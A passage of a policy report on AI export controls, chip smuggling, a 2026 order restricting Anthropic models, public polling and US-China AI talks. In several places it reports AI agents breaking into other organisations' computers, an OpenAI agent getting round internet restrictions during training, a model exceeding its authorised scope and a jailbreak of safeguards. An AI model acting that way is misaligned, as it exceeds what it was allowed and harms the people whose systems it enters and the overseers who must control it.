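| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

The threshold doubled about once a year, largely because ordinary machines kept catching up with it. By 2001 a new desktop computer ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, 10 to 30 times the speed that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992. Buyers could also link cheap computers into clusters, which rules about single machines could not easily prevent.

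Lobbying also helped loosen the controls. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the last increase in the control threshold. An industry coalition had asked for the increase, and the government justified it by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. GAO contacted all ten in 2002 and found that only one was making such a machine. Commerce Department officials had not studied foreign supply, because industry had made its case informally. The State Department replied that clusters had already made control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster could not match a purpose-built machine.

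The new threshold also had little to do with danger. Defense officials told GAO that they had based it on the market and on what they thought they could control. According to GAO, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. A government nuclear weapons agency had concluded in 2001 that machines with an effective speed of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese weapons designers.

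A compute threshold for AI could drift in the same way. Better training methods would give officials a reason to lower the American bill's threshold at each yearly adjustment, but companies would press them to raise it, as computer makers did. The companies could truthfully say that training runs above the threshold had become ordinary.

Cooperation between governments weakened over the same period. Until 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through a committee called CoCom, in which members could block one another's exports. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is voluntary. The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without the other members' agreement, while theirs stayed at 28,000. This difference gave American exporters an advantage over their competitors.

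Exported computers were no easier to track than AI chips are. Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licensing rules and installed them at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory. They were moved to a civilian centre after two years of negotiation. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence, and it ended up at a Chinese military institute in Changsha. It was returned to the United States in 1997. China let American officials visit exported computers from 1998, but China set the schedule, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding.

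The unit of measurement wore out as well. In its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, admitted that MTOPS had "been unable to keep up with advances in computer architecture technology". The new formula counted only arithmetic on long, 64-bit numbers and multiplied a machine's peak speed by a weight. The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which suited weapons research, and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a cluster of ordinary processors reached it at:

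0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion operations per second

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's performance formula, a vector machine reached the export-control threshold at about 0.83 trillion calculations per second. The formula left out calculations on numbers shorter than 64 bits because counting them made cheap processors look up to twice as powerful as they were for scientific work. Developers now train AI models mostly with those shorter numbers, so a formula suited to nuclear simulation would badly understate an AI chip's performance. A treaty that sets limits in a unit of computation will probably need to replace that unit as computing changes.

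### Encryption, free publication and the courts

Software is harder to control than machines because anyone with a copy can make another. Until 1996 the United States classified encryption software as a munition, since it could hide messages from American intelligence agencies. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

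The government controlled the export of encryption programs on floppy disks but not the same text in print, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Zimmermann's supporters used this gap by publishing PGP's code in books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program.

The case before the Ninth Circuit began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export his paper, his program and his instructions in English, though it later gave up its claim to the paper. He sued in 1995. A district judge ruled in his favour, and in May 1999 the appeals court agreed. It held that the regulations were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. Officials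 could refuse a licence on grounds as broad as "national security and foreign policy interests", and applicants could not appeal to a court.

The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion. The government then loosened the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein continued his challenge until 2003, when the district judge held that he had no standing to sue. The litigation put pressure on the government but left no binding precedent from the Ninth Circuit. However, the Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, held in April 2000 that the Constitution protects source code as speech.

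Companies had a commercial reason to oppose the encryption controls. American firms could usually export only weakened products, often with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in about eight days using idle computers. Foreign customers had little reason to buy such software when they could get better elsewhere, and online shops and banks needed strong encryption. From January 2000 companies could export most consumer products with keys of any length after a single government review. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many websites use the weak encryption originally built for export.

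Supporters of controls on AI models can fairly reply that a powerful model is much harder to produce than an encryption program, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips and Bernstein needed only a computer and a good idea. But once someone publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), they are as easy to copy as PGP was. The constitutional argument may also be weaker for weights, because the Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that people write source code for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of weights that way.

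### AI chips and the measures that defined them

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, along with equipment for making them. It used two measures. One multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. The other was how quickly the chip could exchange data with others, which large training runs depend on. A chip generally needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the first measure and 600 gigabytes per second on the second. Nvidia's A100 chip fell just inside both limits, since it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

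312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had the same computing power as the A100 and H100 but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which it could have bought legally.

In October 2023 the department dropped the connection speed criterion and added one for performance density, which is the first score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density criterion, a buyer could combine many small chips that each stayed under the score limit. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. A second tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

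| Nvidia chip | Computing score | Connection speed (GB per second) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the revised rule. Its score of 2,368 was just under 2,400, and its density was about 2.9. For its price, it was poor at training models, but it read its memory faster than an H100, which made it good at running trained models. The rule had concentrated on arithmetic speed while running models was becoming more important.

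These cases show that companies design products around a published limit and that officials can respond. Officials took a year to close the gap in the rules that had allowed sales of the H800. That delay is tolerable when countries are competing to have the better chips, but in a year a country could complete several of the training runs that MIRI's agreement would forbid.

### The January 2025 rule and model weights

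The Biden administration went much further in January 2025, in its last days. Its rule on AI "diffusion" divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, countries such as China and Russia could buy none, and most others faced national limits. The standard limit through 2027 was a total score of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

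The rule was also the first to control model weights specifically. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) if its training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted models with published weights, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published one, because the drafters saw little point in restricting a private model once someone had released an equally good one. The control would have weakened whenever open models improved, wherever their developers lived.

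On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would burden companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. So nobody learned whether exporters could keep to the national limits on chips or whether the control on model weights would have worked.

### Selling H20s and H200s to China

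American policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, although the chip met the published limits. In July Nvidia said it would get licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese authorities had questioned the chip's security and were discouraging companies from buying it.

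In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's computing score, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Under a rule of January 2026, officials review licence applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. *The H200 Paradox* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post from an AI infrastructure company, claimed in February that the State Department was holding up shipment of 400,000 approved H200s. In July the trade publication Forkast reported that the Commerce Department was still issuing licences but that sales remained far below the level of interest. The number of licences is therefore a poor guide to how many chips China received.

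Congress tried to take back some control. In December 2025 Representative Brian Mast, a Republican, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) supports. The bill would treat AI chips somewhat like weapons by requiring the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries. The draft covered any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, Crosley reports. That version would also ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

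Committee support has not been enough to pass chip export controls before. An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers first. It passed the Senate, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence legislation after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House, according to Lawfare. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) described a Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would require licences for advanced chips and forbid blanket approvals. The next day *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Banks's website, reported that senators planned to add it to that year's defence bill, along with the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, and the Chip Security Act, on chip tracking. By early December congressional leaders had reached an agreement on chip tracking that would make location checks compulsory for the first time.

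Over two years, the United States withdrew a worldwide control, banned the H20, allowed it again and opened sales of a much better chip, while the danger its officials described hardly changed. A government that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would presumably be more consistent. But other countries would want assurance that an American promise under a treaty could survive the next election or trade deal.

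### How many chips leak

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports of smuggling deals and other public evidence. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 to $60,000 each, that is about 17,000 to 33,000 chips.

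Prosecutors have dealt with only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 they announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. The smugglers had relabelled the chips with an invented brand. At $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than 4 per cent of the median estimate for one year. Four people charged in Florida in November 2025 had allegedly sent about 400 A100s to China. The Super Micro case of 2026, in which the accused allegedly deceived inspectors, suggests that some schemes are much better organised. Prosecutions reveal smugglers' methods but not how many smugglers go undetected.

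Even the median estimate is less than 1 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI later counted worldwide. As a way to slow China's AI industry, controls that leaked so little of the world's supply would be fairly successful. They would be much less successful at enforcing a low ceiling on training. If someone gathered 140,000 H100s in one place and ran them at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 5.6 × 10^19 operations per second:

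10^24 ÷ (5.6 × 10^19) ≈ 18,000 seconds, or 5 hours

Together, the smuggled chips would need about seven months to reach 10^27 operations, Aguirre's proposed limit. They are probably scattered among many buyers, so any actual group of smugglers would need longer. A government could gather them, however, and also use chips it had bought legally.

Chinese companies have also got round the controls without smuggling, by renting restricted chips in data centres in other countries. The chip rules did not generally forbid this because the chips never entered China. A treaty that covered those countries and required monitoring of what ran on the chips would close this gap.

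### The effect on Chinese computing

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. In April 2025 Epoch AI estimated that American sites had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers and Chinese sites about 15 per cent, though the sample covered no more than a fifth of the world's total. In a later count of chips, it attributed 5.5 per cent to China. That share would be 22 per cent if all the chips with unknown or smaller owners were also there, which is very unlikely.

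Nobody knows how large China's share would have been without the controls, and American companies had more money to spend on data centres anyway. The best evidence that the controls have held Chinese companies back comes from people who saw the shortage directly. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Both men had reasons to stress the effect, but their accounts fit the short supply of chips in China.

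Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the controls a failure. He said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years and that the controls had encouraged Chinese competitors. He has an interest in selling more chips, but his argument matters for a treaty. If the controls push China to build a separate supply chain, inspectors will need Chinese help to track its output, and a threat to cut off chips will be much less effective.

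Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and that the limits on chipmaking equipment slow its development. They are probably right for the next few years, but a country under such controls may not readily join a treaty that makes them permanent.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to particular AI models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its more capable Mythos 5 with added restrictions on cybersecurity work. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company in a letter that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that he threatened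 civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick cited laws that let the government control civilian technology with possible uses in foreign military intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed such a control.

The order relied partly on the American "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic therefore had to cut off its foreign employees as well as customers abroad. The order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening to make sure it complied. Few software companies know their users' nationalities. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers to consider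 whether they now needed to check.

Anthropic believed officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, the company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software faults, and it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government gave no public account of its own at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether the company was playing down a serious problem.

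Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary process for vetting new models. Anthropic said in a statement, reported in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Its staff met officials over the following days, and on 30 June, after a review, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, which had lasted 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

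The order shows that a government can withdraw a leading model very quickly when one company keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers. Officials needed no new law and no inspectors. The order is the closest thing to a trial of the emergency powers that both the British and American bills would give regulators. Had Anthropic published the weights, officials could not have recalled the copies, just as they could not recall PGP by investigating Zimmermann.

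Restricting access by nationality is also poorly suited to the danger. If a model can help someone break into a power station, an American criminal can use it as easily as a foreign one. The feared risk of extinction depends even less on who the user is. A licence requirement for foreigners would have let Anthropic's American employees go on training a more capable model, which is what the proposed bans are meant to stop.

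The restrictions ended so soon that their legality remains largely unsettled. The Commerce Department had previously advised that selling remote use of computing power was not in itself an export, because the provider sent the customer no goods or software. Using a model over the internet looks similar, since the weights never leave the data centre. A court might also object to a licence that officials could refuse without stating a standard, as the Ninth Circuit did in Bernstein's case.

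A law written for dangerous models could avoid some of these problems if it named the forbidden capability and the test for it and gave the developer a right of appeal. Its reach would still depend on where the developer was based. Lutnick could threaten Anthropic with prosecution because it is an American company, but a letter to a Chinese laboratory would have had no such force.

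## Surveys, exercises and the conduct of governments and companies

Even a ban that inspectors could verify would need governments willing to adopt it. Polls suggest that most American voters would support some restriction on superintelligence, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the question asked. Governments and companies have so far done much less than the polls might lead us to expect.

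### What Americans tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll to accompany its October 2025 statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, describes a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The poll found that 64 per cent opposed developing "superhuman AI" under current conditions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, that figure includes 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 per cent who thought developers should go ahead only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe.

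The British and American bills would ban superintelligence permanently, which only 30 per cent of respondents clearly want. The October 2025 statement better matches the views of the full 64 per cent, since it would lift the prohibition once scientists and the public were satisfied.

Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but they also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. Critics of the extinction argument dispute that claim, and the description did not include their reasons.

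Many respondents also supported policies that conflict with one another. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until safety was proven. Regulating AI like ordinary software was more popular than the pause. Among people who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was their most popular option. Because many respondents supported several policies, the results do not show which one they would choose if they could have only one.

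Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, overstated the survey's results when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as quoted in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. His figure seems to come from the 5 per cent who supported fast, unregulated development. But 16 per cent of respondents were content for companies to develop superhuman AI, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16 per cent had no clear position.

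Bryson Gillette also reported that people who knew more about AI worried more. Of those with high knowledge scores, 79 per cent called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those with low scores. The finding is partly circular, because respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who believes those things is likely to worry more, whatever else they know.

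A few days later the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults about AI in general and found mixed views of its risks and benefits. The two results are compatible, since a person can like today's AI and still oppose superintelligence.

Several pollsters asked related questions after the summer of 2026. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and AI researchers had begun to warn publicly of extinction. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* covers a survey by Politico. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes interviews with 2,051 adults. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports results from the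 Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports results from ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

| Poll (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September | Support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico, September | Pause or continue the development of more advanced models? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
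| CBS/YouGov, September | What should happen to AI development? | Slow it down; very few would stop it |
| AP-NORC, October | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Politico, September | How great is the risk that AI could wipe out human society? | 63% moderate or greater |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | How great is the risk of human extinction from AI? | 33% high |

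The last two results are consistent because the 63 per cent includes people who see only a moderate risk, while the 33 per cent leaves them out. A campaigner can accurately quote the higher figure and a sceptic the lower one.

Support for a pause varies in a similar way. Leaving out people who gave no preference, 73 per cent backed the proposal in the Data for Progress poll and 61 per cent chose a pause in Politico's. Data for Progress described a specific bill to likely voters, while Politico offered continued development as an alternative. The Sanders and Casar proposal still had appeal beyond the left, with 63 per cent of Republicans supporting it.

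Opinion may also have changed less since 2023 than the headlines suggest. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 30 per cent of respondents in an earlier survey thought the pace of AI development was fine, 2.5 per cent thought it too slow and 19 per cent were uncertain, which leaves about 48 per cent who thought it too fast. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave one of the three main answers, so the results are easier to compare if the earlier survey's uncertain respondents are excluded. The share who thought AI was moving too fast then rises to 60 per cent, close to the 64 per cent of October 2026.

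The strongest argument against a ban in American politics is that China would take the lead. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, in which 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Respondents also considered five versions of the case for beating China, and a majority rejected each one. In the CBS poll three years later, most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. They may have been thinking of AI in general rather than superintelligence, the subject of the earlier poll, but a politician could still use the polls to support either position.

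All these polls are of Americans. A treaty would also need China's leaders, who do not face competitive elections.

### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Scher and colleagues cite this survey in support of their treaty. Everyone invited had published at a leading AI conference or in a leading AI journal, but only about 15 per cent replied, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part.

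Wording affected the answers here too. One group of researchers estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and gave a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second median should be no higher than the first. The 2022 survey showed the same reversal. The estimates are evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they are too unstable to use in a calculation that depends on whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent.

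Researchers were also much less keen than the public to slow AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower than the current rate, 38 per cent faster and 27 per cent no change. Those answers are now three years old, and AI has improved greatly since.

Familiarity with the extinction argument may explain some of the disagreement. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument's claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek resources and resist shutdown. Experts who have not encountered a central step in the argument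 cannot be counted as accepting or rejecting it.

People with good forecasting records have been less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median "superforecaster" put it at 0.38 per cent. But the superforecasters also gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to discount their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, though not necessarily their estimates of extinction risk.

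Some employees of AI companies are more alarmed. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that many colleagues privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads some of Anthropic's safety research, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, but described the risk from present models as low. These people know the technology well, and some gave up good jobs. However, they chose to speak, and many went into safety research because they were already worried, so their views don't show what a typical AI engineer thinks.

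### Playing out a race

In *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop role-playing exercise, teams act as governments and leading AI companies and decide over several simulated years what to build, what to steal and whether to cooperate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games. Races between teams often made the simulated world less stable. Players reached international agreements but had trouble keeping them robust. Weak cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

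In a 2025 exercise by RAND, an American research institute, participants played senior national security officials during a wave of cyberattacks. They did not know at first whether a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own was responsible, and the right response depended on the answer. The exercise showed that governments lack a way to ask a rival they suspect whether it has itself lost control of an AI system.

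The AI Futures Project also ran about 25 exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. The scenario has one ending in which the United States and China race and another in which the leading American project slows down. The exercises helped the writers imagine how people might react, but they do not make either ending more likely.

The outcomes of such games depend on the designers' rules. If the rules make a hurried project likely to end in disaster, players who hurry will see many disasters. Players also lose nothing by making a generous offer, and a researcher playing the Chinese president may not think as he does. The games are more useful for finding options and missing preparations than for predicting whether the United States and China would sign a treaty.

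### The White House and Congress

President Trump said of superintelligence at the United Nations in September 2026 that America would "encourage it, not rein it in". In the same speech he announced that government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Common Dreams inferred that he did not know the usual meaning of "superintelligence". He may therefore have been promising to encourage AI in general, and official American statements since then may use the word in the same broad sense.

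According to The Standard, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences before the release of new models, although it includes some national security measures. Vice President J.D. Vance has told AI companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", but the administration has not made that advice a rule.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. It also does not limit what the companies may build, so a board could continue a training run that an auditor had told it was dangerous.

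Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original supporters of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, wanted a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Control of the committees will make hearings and votes easier to arrange. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a ban would require many Republicans to vote for it or Trump to change his mind. A narrower measure attached to a spending or defence bill, as with chip tracking, has a better chance.

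The AP-NORC poll gives both parties some reason to act. It found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control. Few thought either party would handle AI better.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. China calls the talks a dialogue on AI. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would resume by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"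 dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

An incident channel would provide some of what the players in RAND's exercise lacked. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who thinks a likely trigger for its use is an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

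Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release. He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI and that AI should not conduct major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's official news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". The agreement concerns who gives orders to AI and does not limit how capable AI may become.

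Competition continued during the same week. The Commerce Department moved to close the loophole in the earlier controls by restricting chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies could rent computing power. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, a Taiwanese news report, reports that Bessent said keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

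UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the second round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Three days earlier, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a standard would go further than an incident channel because it would apply before anything had gone wrong, but it would still allow both countries to keep building more capable AI.

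### What China and Britain have proposed

China has made several proposals, none of which would ban superintelligence. In 2023 it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it offered to host in Shanghai. Its foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). That would give poorer countries a voice and make it harder for the United States to set the rules. A UN-led approach conflicts with MIRI's plan for a two-member council, though the foreign ministry has said it is willing to keep talking to the United States separately.

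Chinese authorities recognise the danger in principle. A safety framework they published in September 2025 includes loss of human control among the risks of AI. A government that holds this view might be receptive to a treaty, but it might also conclude that it can manage the risk itself.

The British government refused to support Sobel's bill, and within days more than 70 parliamentarians from several parties called on the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt it. Sobel noted in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the government's AI Security Institute, has said the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet. Britain would lose little by changing its position, because few of the companies a ban would stop are British. For the same reason, its example might not persuade the countries where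 those companies are based.

### Pauses by companies

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it rewrote that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the race models described earlier, and it makes the promise weakest in a close race, when developers have most reason to neglect safety.

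Companies did pause some work later that year, after their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes stopping part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delaying its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then announced a much broader pause on training, testing and using its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

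These cases show that a pause is possible despite competition, since OpenAI stopped valuable work while its rivals carried on. But the companies acted after specific failures, decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume, and kept releasing other models. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. Outsiders also had to take the companies' word for most of this, which a rival government would not do under a treaty.

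### Slowing down or stopping

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg was less convinced that the whole industry needed to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns.

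People who favour pacing expect that extra time would make AI safer, because evaluators could find faults, engineers could fix them, and hospitals, banks and governments could prepare for more capable systems. They also argue that companies can start pacing without a treaty or a legal definition of superintelligence, and that patients would not have to give up the medical advances that more capable AI might bring. Most respondents to the CBS poll similarly wanted AI to slow down but not stop.

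Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, replies that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat", because a company that reaches superintelligence two years late will still have built something nobody can control. Sanders likewise said that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Both would let most AI work continue, so their demand is in one respect narrower than a general slowdown.

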